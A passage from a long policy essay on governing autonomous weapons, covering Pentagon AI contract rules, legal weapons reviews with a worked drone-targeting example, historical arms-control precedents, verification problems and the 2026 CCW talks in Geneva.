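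Congress could make the directive harder to weaken. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would require a way for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a register of failures and near misses. It gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, so legislators would also have to fund the tests they require. The committee also called to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the bill accepts autonomous weapons and regulates how officials approve them.

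### When the law is the main limit left

Until 2026, the law, the Pentagon's own policies and the supplier's terms of use could all limit what the Pentagon did with a commercial AI model. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI within 180 days. A supplier that accepts the clause can no longer forbid lawful uses. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, and Liang reads the order as implying that the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints. The law is then the only one of the three limits that neither the supplier nor the Pentagon can change.

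The clause changes who decides doubtful cases, though it does not make any unlawful use lawful. No American law bans fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic objects that AI is too unreliable for them, but under the new clause a military lawyer must judge whether a commander could expect the weapon to tell soldiers from civilians where it will be used. If the lawyer thinks so, the supplier has no contractual ground to object.

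Trump's memorandum also limits what a supplier can do after delivery. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. A company that discovers a dangerous fault could therefore report it but could not switch the system off on its own. The limit on modifications also helps legal reviewers, because a supplier cannot quietly replace the version they approved.

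Legal advisers can enforce this limit only if they are independent enough to refuse. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is legally sound, but operators depend on lawyers and engineers to tell them honestly what the software does. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said that he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. Their successors have the same legal powers but know that their predecessors were dismissed.

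The lawyers also have less time to review some weapons. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the purchase of counter-drone weapons, and he reissued it in corrected form in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and the services are to share completed reviews, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the Pentagon's announcement. Ten days may be enough for a familiar gun on a new mount, but it is short for recognition software whose test results a lawyer must first understand. Sharing reviews also gives fewer people a chance to notice a mistake. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, avoids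 extensive review (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*), so how closely lawyers examine software that identifies targets for a gun will depend heavily on how officials classify it.

### An update to a drone's software

In a hypothetical case, an army flies attack drones that search an area for military vehicles, and the supplier offers an update that finds trucks more reliably. The legal adviser cannot change the camera, the software's training images, or the operator's screen, which shows a small still image and a confidence score. Replacing any of them would take months.

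In tests, the old version finds 80 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. The update finds 95 per cent and mistakes 3 per cent. The update also finds 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. The adviser applies these rates to a stretch of the front with ten military and ten civilian trucks, and to a town road with ten military trucks, ten tanks and 500 civilian trucks.

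| Software and permitted target | Place | Military vehicles found | Civilian trucks marked by mistake | Civilian share of everything marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, trucks | Front | 8 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Update, trucks | Front | 9.5 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Old version, trucks | Town road | 8 | 5 | 38% |
| Update, trucks | Town road | 9.5 | 15 | 61% |
| Update, tanks only | Town road | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |

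With the update, moving the drone from the town road to the front cuts the civilian share from 61 to 3 per cent. Limiting its targets to tanks cuts the share to 5 per cent even on the town road. In this example, the adviser's choice of place and target matters much more than the supplier's choice of software.

Search time matters for a similar reason. If 100 civilian trucks an hour use a road, a drone that searches for an hour will wrongly mark three of them on average. A drone that searches for five minutes will wrongly mark one truck on about every fourth flight.

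Human approval helps less than it seems to. If trials show that operators looking at the small image reject half of the false targets and none of the real ones, 44 per cent of the trucks they approve on the town road would still be civilian. The adviser should therefore not accept approval on this screen as enough to make truck attacks there lawful, even if the rules formally require nothing more.

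A reasonable legal opinion might allow the drone to attack tanks for up to 15 minutes after launch in a marked area that civilians have left. It might allow attacks on trucks only when a pilot identifies the truck on live video, and forbid them when the link fails. The adviser must also decide when an approval expires. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. American policy is unclear on whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. The adviser could settle this in advance by ending the approval once the tanks leave the marked area.

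Features that are already settled still limit the legal adviser's opinion. If the training pictures contained no local types of ambulance, the adviser cannot add them, but can demand a test with such ambulances and refuse the update if the software marks them as targets. Under the American directive, the drone does not need the senior review if a pilot still chooses each vehicle. If the drone chooses and the update adds trucks to its targets for the first time, the change is probably substantial enough to require a new review.

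### Who should apply the law, and when

The legal scholar Tim McFarland argued in 2016 that legal analysis should centre on the people who develop and use automated military systems. A program carries out instructions that people wrote, and the law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states. This approach is useful because it replaces the vague question of what a machine may do with questions about what named people did.

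In 2026, the United States bombed a girls' school in Iran that it had mistaken for a military target, killing more than 100 people. The planning involved an AI targeting system, but the government has not published its investigation, so nobody outside it can tell whether the software contributed to the mistake. Under McFarland's approach, investigators would ask who supplied the information about the building, who approved the system for such targets, and who checked the result before the attack. The approach is weakest when each person acted reasonably and the harm came from their combined actions.

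A common objection to weapons reviews is that they come too late, and the drone case supports it. By the time a lawyer sees a finished drone, the ministry has spent the money and soldiers are waiting for the weapon, so the lawyer can attach conditions but can hardly ask for a different screen. The case does not show a flaw in Article 36, which already applies when a state studies or develops a weapon, and the ICRC's 2006 guide advises states to begin reviewing early. A ministry could put a lawyer on the team that writes the requirement, when it is still easy to give the operator ten more seconds. But in September 2026, after pressure from the United States and Russia, the Geneva experts dropped references to the design and development of autonomous weapons from their report, according to IANS.

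In *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers*, an essay from the late 2010s, US Air Force colonel Walter Coppersmith argued that weapons would soon act too fast for human advisers to keep up. He wanted military lawyers to build their own legal software, train it, and supply it to the units that develop and operate autonomous weapons. His model was the law firm Clifford Chance, which had added its own expertise to a commercial program for reviewing company documents.

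Part of Coppersmith's evidence was a 2016 prediction by experts that AI would fully replace between 20 and 50 per cent of legal work within five years, which did not happen. But his proposal is more practical now than when he made it, because today's language models can draft a passable legal memo in seconds.

Legal software may repeat the weapon's mistakes. If a drone wrongly marks ten civilian trucks as military, a checker with its own camera might catch nine of the errors. A legal program that relies on the drone's label would catch none, because attacking a truck labeled military would appear lawful. Proportionality is even harder to check, because the program would need information about who lives near the target and how much military advantage the commander expects from destroying it.

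Software is better suited to checks that a lawyer can define beforehand, such as whether the drone is inside its permitted area, whether the approval has expired, or whether a hospital stands within 500 metres. A lawyer who puts the hospital rule into the drone gives the legal advice before the flight, and someone still has to keep the list of hospitals up to date.

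## When limits can be set, and whether they can be checked

A legal adviser can restrict only their own army. Rival states will hold back together only if they agree on a limit, but according to the second half of the fourth premise, they could never tell whether the others were keeping to it. States may also write a rule too early, before they understand a weapon, or too late, after their forces have come to rely on it.

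This is the Collingridge dilemma, which Arthur recognised when he advised governments to act early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but does not know what harm it will do, and by the time it knows, changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that remain easy to correct, since nobody can foresee all the effects. Arthur's model covers the growing difficulty of change, but the history of weapons law is a better test of whether rules made before the harm is known are useless.

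### Three attempts to act early

Percy and Renic, in *International Affairs* (2025), studied three weapons or practices that states tried to regulate before armies had used them widely.

The first explosive bullets were meant for ammunition wagons and went off only against hard surfaces. By 1867 newer ones also exploded inside a human body, so their effect on soldiers was easy to predict. Russia offered to give them up if others did, and in 1868 nineteen European states signed the St Petersburg Declaration, which renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. It applied only to wars among the signatories, because Britain wanted to remain free to use the bullets in its colonies. The drafters did not foresee the dum-dum bullet, which Britain began making in the 1890s. It expands in the body without exploding. Critics in the British parliament complained that the new bullet broke the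 spirit of the declaration, and the Hague conference of 1899 banned it partly because it resembled explosive bullets. Some governments mainly wanted to deprive Britain of a useful weapon, but Britain accepted the ban by 1907.

States knew much less about bombing from the air. In 1899 they banned it for only five years, because bombs dropped from balloons were inaccurate and they expected steerable airships to do better. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed it. Britain had refused the original ban but now wanted to extend it, fearing that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Too few states ratified the renewal, although the conference forbade attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns. An Italian pilot dropped bombs during a war in Libya in 1911, and by 1918 every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities.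 Governments never adopted the air warfare rules that a commission of jurists drafted in 1923. An American proposal to abolish bombers failed at the disarmament conference of 1932–34, partly because delegates worried that civil aircraft could do the same job. States did not agree on a full set of rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, in Additional Protocol I.

Blinding lasers came closest to a successful ban in advance. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons when Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, but most governments thought a laser that blinded soldiers was science fiction. The ICRC compared blinding lasers with the gas that had blinded men in the First World War. In early 1995 two laser weapons that could be used against people went on sale, and governments became more concerned. The Pentagon reversed its position and cancelled its programme.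 That October the parties to the CCW added a protocol against lasers designed to blind permanently. It had 110 parties in July 2024, according to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*.

The laser ban came when both of Collingridge's difficulties were small. Governments could see that the weapon was real, and no army had yet built units around it. The same was true of the bullets banned in 1868. The dilemma was worst for bombing, because by the time governments learned what aircraft could do, the most advanced air powers no longer wanted a ban.

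Percy and Renic conclude that early rules can help later ones even when they seem to fail. In 1915 France justified its first large raid on German factories by saying the factories made poison gas, which suggests that it felt a need to excuse the bombing. The League of Nations cited the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it judged the atomic bombings.

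Those examples show that governments and courts used the old rules in argument, but not that fewer civilians died. The horror of the Second World War might also have led to the 1977 rules without those of 1899. With three cases, and no comparison with weapons that nobody tried to regulate early, the claim is plausible but unproven. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a report by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, offers related evidence. All six disarmament treaties it examines followed weaker agreements. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, for example, came after a 1980 protocol that many had considered a failure. But the list leaves out weak agreements that led nowhere. The mine rules also came decades after armies began using mines, so late rules can grow stronger too.

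A stronger objection is that the ban on blinding lasers is a weak precedent for autonomous weapons. Armies lost little by giving up these lasers, since they may still use "dazzlers", which blind people only for a short time. A drone that can still hit its target under jamming is far more valuable to them.

It is too late to limit those weapons before their first use. Percy and Renic accept that the campaign for a preventive ban appears to have failed, but they deny that this rules out later controls, which could build on years of work on defining human control. States also face the dilemma at different times. A government that has not yet bought drones that choose their own targets can study the war in Ukraine before it has any switching costs.

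### What made past limits last

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present. They attribute success or failure to how much states want a limit and how well they can carry it out. States want a limit more if a weapon seems especially cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising, and less if it is useful. States can carry out a limit if it is clear, if forces can keep to it in combat, if each side can see what the others do, and if only a few states need to agree.

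Most of these factors make it hard to limit drones that choose their own targets. The drones are useful under jamming, governments still disagree about what counts as autonomous, and cheap parts let many states build them, so many states would have to join an agreement. Keeping machines out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons is easier because the rule is simple and few states need to accept it. But states could not see whether their rivals were obeying the rule, so the American and Chinese pledge of 2024 depends on both states wanting to keep humans in control of those decisions.

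States sometimes keep to limits on weapons that have high military value. Poison gas is useful even as a threat, because soldiers who fear it must fight in masks that restrict their breathing and vision. Most states have still kept to the ban on using it, partly because they expect an enemy to retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth note that Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it.

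They also find that total bans have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation. German bombers then hit central London by mistake one night, Britain responded, and the restraint collapsed. A recognition error by an automated weapon could likewise end an arrangement that neither side wanted to break. Complicated rules have worked mainly in peacetime and between two parties, as in the nuclear missile treaties between Washington and Moscow.

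States tend to ban outright the weapons they value least, so some of the success that Scharre and Lamberth credit to the simplicity of these bans may come from the weapons' low military value. They also chose their explanatory factors after studying the outcomes and have not tested them on new cases. Their finding that legal status made little difference is easier to accept, since states broke binding treaties in both world wars and have kept some informal agreements.

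Arms control can be path dependent too. The modern bans on gas and germ weapons built on ancient prohibitions of poison, and the ban on cluster munitions followed the one on landmines. The resulting rules are sometimes illogical. For example, the treaty on chemical weapons lets police use tear gas on rioters but forbids soldiers to use it against enemy troops. If diplomats now adopt a definition of autonomous weapons for convenience, it could be hard to change later.

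### Telling a weapon from a civilian product

How well states can monitor each other depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that almost every military technology has civilian uses, so the existence of those uses cannot by itself explain why states limit some weapons and not others. They use two other measures.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how its makers develop it, where its owners deploy it and how quickly they could convert it to the other use. If the two uses look alike, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it widely, an inspector checking one weapon may learn secrets about many others, so governments refuse to let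 inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of poor distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", where states are least able to tolerate the inspections they most need.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, and Moscow refused the inspections that Washington wanted. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and building larger rockets for space flight. American intelligence could now distinguish the two, Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two states agreed on limits.

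Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian activity in space.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, which they split into 29 episodes because some of the technologies changed over time. By their coding, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Their results can also be used to count more simply how often states reached any agreement.

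| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Spread of the technology | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrow | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Yes | Wide | 16 | 16 | Warships |
| No | Narrow | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| No | Wide | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons |

States reached agreements in all 18 episodes in which outsiders could tell military from civilian uses, but in only 4 of the 11 in which they could not. Being able to tell the uses apart therefore seems to matter more than how widely the technology has spread. The only agreement on a technology that was both widespread and hard to tell apart in this way is the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it in ways that were hard to detect.

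The count has weaknesses. It includes agreements that victors imposed on defeated states, and it does not show whether states complied. Vaynman and Volpe also coded the technologies and outcomes themselves, although they published their coding rules. They explain in their online appendix that adding technologies such as semiconductors would have exaggerated the support for their theory, because states had little reason to limit those technologies. States may also have had little reason to limit motor vehicles, which Vaynman and Volpe kept and counted as strong support.

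The study places cyber weapons in the dead zone, which fits how hard it is to tell an intruder's tools from a penetration tester's. Export controls on hacking tools exist, but the study excludes controls on most technology that is not itself a weapon. Before 2006, states had agreed on drone limits that they checked with their own intelligence. Drones entered the dead zone after that, as cheap civilian models spread.

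AI models probably belong in the dead zone too, since armed forces and offices can use the same model and only the software could show its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face insurmountable problems. But the largest models need many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could restrict those chips, as the United States did in 2020 when it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced ones. Such restrictions could slow a rival's progress on large models, but they would not reveal how anyone used them. They would also do little to limit recognition software that runs on a drone's $100 computer.

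Autonomous weapons do not fit the scheme neatly, because it compares weapons with civilian goods. A Patriot battery is easy to tell from a civilian product, but an observer cannot easily tell whether its crew approves each launch. A rule on autonomy has to distinguish two versions of the same weapon, which can be harder than distinguishing a weapon from a civilian machine.

### Two identical drones

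Suppose a treaty bans weapons from attacking targets that no person has approved. One party builds two drones that have the same airframe, camera, warhead, computer and radio, and differ only in one software setting. Drone A shows its operator a possible target and waits for approval. Drone B attacks as soon as it recognises a target.

Inspectors who visit the factory can count and measure the drones, but they cannot tell by looking which version of the software each one holds. If the state lets them read the software on drones they pick at random, they can learn which version those drones hold that day. But the owner could change the setting after they left, as Wallach warned, and Scharre and Lamberth add that updating software is far easier than building more missiles. A rival that read the software would also learn how the drone recognises tanks, and so how to hide them. New methods might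 let inspectors confirm what a program does without seeing all of it, but they would not prevent a later update.

Engineers could put the restriction in the hardware instead. The circuit that arms the warhead could require a coded message from the operator's console, and inspectors could open a few drones to check the circuit. Turning a warehouse of A drones into B drones would then take workers and new parts rather than an overnight update. But drone A could not attack once an enemy jammed its radio link, and armies want drone B mainly because it can attack despite jamming. The owner could also program the console to send the message automatically, so the circuit would make cheating harder without proving that a person decided to attack.

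Physical inspection is better at showing that human control is missing than that it is present. If a drone has no receiver and no cable, nobody can approve a target that it finds in flight. But its operators may have chosen a fixed target before launch, which was one of the doubts about the drone at Zaporizhzhia.

Attack records could show more. For every strike, the drone could save the image the operator saw, the time of approval and the operator's identity. The state could lodge a coded fingerprint of each record with a neutral body on the same day, so that any later change to the record could be detected. Investigators could then look for suspicious patterns, such as one operator approving 30 targets in a minute. At an average of two seconds per decision, those approvals would mean little. But a state could invent a record from the start or leave out a strike, and no record can show whether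 the operator understood the image.

Wreckage gives investigators evidence that the weapon's owner does not control. Suppose 5 per cent of a state's attacks break the rule, and examining a wreck from such an attack reveals the violation one time in four. Investigators who examined 240 randomly chosen wrecks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, and would expect to find three. If 1 per cent of the wrecks from lawful attacks also looked suspicious, they would expect about two false alarms as well, so one suspicious wreck would prove little. Real wrecks are not a random sample, and a state could encrypt its drones' computers or make them erase themselves, though the owner of the drone at Zaporizhzhia had done neither.

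Rules on use can be checked without examining software. If a treaty forbids both piloted and autonomous drones to attack in towns, investigators need to establish only where a drone struck and who sent it. Limits on size or payload also avoid the question of software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, is a precedent. But a broad rule also takes away drones under a pilot's full control, and few armies would accept that now.

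Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour when they cannot limit the technology. But other states can respond to a breach of such limits only after the harm is done.

### How much checking is enough

The repeated prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of rivalry suggests that a limit can be worthwhile even if inspectors miss many violations, though sceptics often assume they must catch nearly all of them. The scores are again 3 each for joint restraint, 4 for fielding alone and 2 each if both field, and d is again the chance of another round. In each round, q is the chance that a rival notices a secret violation. A state that cheats gets 4 in every round until its rival notices, and 2 in every round after that. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if q is at least (1 − d)/d. If secret fielding scores 6 instead of 4, the minimum q is three times as high.

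| Chance of another round (d) | Detection needed if cheating scores 4 | Detection needed if cheating scores 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 67% | No chance is enough |

Two rivals that expect to face each other for a long time may therefore need only weak checks, if cheating brings only a modest advantage. Drones can meet that condition better than nuclear weapons because a hidden stock of drone B would seldom decide a war by itself. But if a swarm could destroy an air force in one night, the right-hand column would be too optimistic.

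False alarms can also end an agreement that both states are honoring. If investigators wrongly reported a violation in one round out of ten, and each report ended the agreement, it would last ten rounds on average. The states would need a way to discuss a suspicious attack before either abandoned its restraint.

Limits on autonomy are also easiest to check in wartime, when a state has the most to gain from breaking them. Attack records and wreckage exist only once drones are in use, which is mostly during war. In peacetime, a rival sees identical drones in a warehouse and has to guess which software they will carry.

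### Is it true that nobody can check?

The second half of the fourth premise holds for the limit campaigners have most often demanded, which is that drones wait for a person's approval. No known method would let one state confirm before a war that another state's drones will always do so. Hardware locks would only make cheating slower and more expensive.

States can check some joint limits because they can determine the size and number of many weapons, where those weapons strike and what they hit, and sometimes whether a weapon could have received an order. They have also kept some agreements without formal inspections, including the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although armies had less reason to cheat on those bans than they would on limits on drones.

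The need for verification therefore narrows the choice of limits but still leaves states some options. A rule is easier to enforce the more it relies on features outsiders can see, but it may then also forbid more weapons that are under full human control. Governments have to decide how many of those weapons they would give up for a rule they could check, and how far they would trust other states to comply without verification in order to keep them.

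## The arms control options that remain

In autumn 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on a text about autonomous weapons but not on whether it should ever become binding.

### Where the talks stand

The CCW's expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report the following week at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirm that humanitarian law covers it, require control and human judgment, and list measures on testing, risk and accountability.

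The text reached consensus only after American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, as РБК-Україна reports. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The French delegate named several gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and is not a step towards a treaty.

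The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block a resolution there, but its resolutions do not bind states. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the Assembly requested a report on autonomous weapons in 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and approved consultations in New York in 2024, by 166 to 3. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voting against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, neither of which started treaty talks. India opposed the 2023 text in committee, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, but was not among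 the five opponents in 2026.

Russia blocked the agenda when the Review Conference opened on 16 November, demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed completing negotiations on a binding agreement within a year. The United States offered non-binding guidelines that would take five years to write.

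The parties reached a compromise on 21 November. The expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028, and then recommend its legal form. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to conference president Julien Thöni, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Supporters of a treaty argued that the weapons were spreading faster than diplomats could respond. Austria also feared that, without common rules, each state would interpret existing law differently. Russia answered that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called restrictions "premature", according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The American delegate wanted the experts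 to spend more time on how existing law applies. India's delegate said that countries face different security conditions and that rules should not hold back legitimate research.

Reports of the French and German positions conflict. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists both countries among at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("The killer robots are already here"), which relays a Guardian report, lists both among the arms producers that opposed a binding law, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. In September the French delegate had said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work with others towards a mandate everybody could accept. Each report may reflect part of the French position.

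Support also shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. The committee's call for negotiations won 163 votes, but only about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, about half its members.

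### Six options compared

| Option | What it would limit | What is already beyond its reach | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding bans on some autonomous weapons, with rules for the rest | Unpredictable weapons, weapons that target people, and the targets of all others | The recognition software itself | The ICRC and about 100 states |
| Non-binding instrument | How armed forces test, review and supervise weapons, if they choose to comply | Forces that ignore it | The United States and Türkiye |
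| Treaty outside the CCW | The weapons and exports of states that join | The arsenals of states that stay out | Campaign groups and some treaty supporters |
| Ban on machines deciding nuclear launches | One decision | Automated sensors and warning systems | 118 states in a 2025 vote, though few nuclear powers |
| Declarations and exchanges of information | Secrecy about reviews, tests and accidents | The weapons themselves | Several dozen states |
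| Controls on parts and suppliers | Sales of chips, components and AI services | Parts already in circulation and software anyone can download | Exporting states |

### Bans on some weapons and rules for the rest

The ICRC regards the experts' text as a good enough basis for negotiations but too weak for a treaty. The draft it assessed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) already prohibited the use of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The ICRC wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

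The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. The restriction to military objects addresses targets whose status can change. A tank is always a military object, but a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying troops may have returned to ordinary service by the time the drone arrives.

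These rules would separate the earlier cases fairly cleanly. A ship's gun could still shoot down missiles. A drone could still hunt tanks, because its software would be looking for a vehicle, even though the crew would probably die. A close-in gun could not fire by itself at troops on a shore. If the Ukrainian analysis of the Zaporizhzhia drone is right, the drone's attack would have broken the rules, because a petrol station's propane tanks are not military by nature.

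The restriction would hamper armies most on supply roads. An army truck is military by nature, but a civilian pickup that soldiers have borrowed is a target only because of its use. A pilot who sees soldiers loading ammunition into the pickup may attack it. A drone searching for targets on its own would have to leave it alone, even in a war where both sides move much of their supplies in civilian vehicles.

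States cannot control the ability to recognise people, because ordinary cameras already have it and engineers could retrain software that finds tanks to find soldiers. The ban could still apply to the targets that an armed force loads into its weapons. The ICRC's proposed wording is close to the 1997 mine ban's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which covers mines exploded by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Both definitions depend on what sets off the weapon, so diplomats would not have to define artificial intelligence.

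States that border Russia would be the hardest to keep in such a treaty if Russia stayed out. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine ban because they feel threatened by Russia, and ThePrint lists such withdrawals among the pressures on the Geneva talks. A reciprocity clause could help keep these states in. Many states joined the 1925 ban on using poison gas while reserving the right to retaliate with gas, and a ban on drones that hunt people could likewise lapse against an enemy who used them. Such a clause would make joining less risky but weaken protection for civilians and wounded soldiers, who gain nothing when their own side retaliates.

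### A non-binding instrument

The new mandate is most likely to produce a non-binding text, because Russia and the United States can each block anything stronger. That text could repeat the agreed elements and add guidance on testing, legal reviews and operator training. Türkiye's delegate has described the current text as a technical reference and does not want it to require states to share source code or training data.

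Such a text could still affect weapons if ministries used it in their contracts. For example, the July draft of the experts' report called for tests in realistic and variable surroundings. Without any foreign government's agreement, a procurement office could make those tests a condition of payment and refuse to pay a supplier that had tested a drone only in clear weather over open fields. A group of allies could also require the same tests before their forces share drones, and a larger group would give suppliers more reason to meet its standard everywhere.

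As with exemptions for air defence systems, vague wording could let a drone maker present a six-second veto as human control. Officials could reduce that risk by stating what the operator must be able to see and how long a decision should take. The United States and Russia resisted much weaker requirements in September, so such specific rules would probably have to come from national regulations or a smaller group of states.

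Switzerland is open to combining binding and non-binding parts. A short protocol might ban unpredictable weapons while a separate guide covers testing. This would give states that oppose new law something to sign, but it would also let them accept the guide and reject the protocol.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere". States did this with cluster munitions. After talks stalled in the CCW, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a ban in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch was probably thinking of that process when she told the November conference that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

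The General Assembly offers another route. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, but within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Russia and the United States never joined, but China did in 2020. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also began with a vote in the Assembly, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it. The two treaties differ mainly in what they require of the strongest states. The Arms Trade Treaty required exporters to assess the risks of their sales, which several already did, while the nuclear treaty would require nuclear-armed states to disarm.

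Panama's delegate suggested a way around the deadlock within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least 18, can have a conference called on a proposed new protocol. The conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, which was by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations over Russia's objection but probably not finish them.

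Supporters of a treaty disagree about leaving the CCW. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September that splitting the issue between forums would deepen divisions. South Korea and India also oppose parallel sets of rules, and Russia calls other forums counterproductive. Russia's position is easy to understand because it has a veto in the CCW. South Africa's argument is stronger because a treaty that leaves out the main users of a weapon may change little.

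Treaties can still affect countries that do not join them. The United States had not joined the ban on cluster munitions, but Textron, the last American company making them, announced in 2016 that it would stop, citing the political climate as well as weak orders. But when the war in Ukraine created a need for shells, the United States began sending cluster munitions there in 2023, and both sides used such weapons in the war. Demand for attack drones is already far greater than demand for cluster munitions was in 2016, so concern for reputation alone would probably not drive drone makers out of the business.

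A treaty on autonomous weapons would be more likely to succeed if its parties agreed not to supply the weapons to anyone and to train their own forces without them, but could still fight alongside US forces. The Convention on Cluster Munitions lets its parties take part in operations with states that have not joined. Without a similar clause, most NATO members would probably not join a treaty on autonomous weapons.

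### A ban on machines that launch nuclear weapons

The narrowest option would keep nuclear launch decisions under human control. The United States and China made a political commitment to this in 2024, and France, Britain and the United States made a similar joint commitment in 2022.

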